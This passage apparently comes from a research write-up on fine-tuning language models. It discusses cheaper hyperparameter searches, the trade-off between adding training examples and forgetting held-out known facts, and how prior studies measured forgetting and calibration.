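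This search needed four runs per task instead of 21. When tested on existing results, it found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam scored 2.72 points below the best. One of the four runs checks a larger batch size, so a developer who keeps the batch size fixed would need about three runs per combination, or 18 for the whole grid.

They also found that testing only MMLU, mathematics problems and refusals of harmful requests led to the same settings for tool use and the bar exam as using all nine tests. But none of the nine tests measures recall of held-out known facts, so a developer worried about hallucination would have to add a test for it.

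The results then show when to stop adding examples. Suppose that going from 2,000 to 8,000 examples raises the task score by 1 point but lowers accuracy on held-out known facts by 3 points. The smaller set is better unless one point on the new task matters more than three points on known facts. Repeating the closest comparisons with different random samples would help rule out luck, especially at the smallest sizes.

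### Who has done this?

Joshi and colleagues come closest to the full procedure because they tune the learning rate for both gain and retention, but they don't vary the number of examples or track calibration. Kopiczko and colleagues vary examples and epochs separately but tune the learning rate at only one size. They also measure forgetting on MMLU, and find that many passes over 200 examples cause less of it than a single pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. MMLU is a limited check because multiple-choice scores can hold steady while written answers get worse.

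Ye and colleagues sorted facts by familiarity but didn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps. *Confident in a Confidence Score* held the number of steps fixed, but it measured only how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. Combining these designs would show whether the dataset size that gives the best task score also preserves known facts and reliable confidence.
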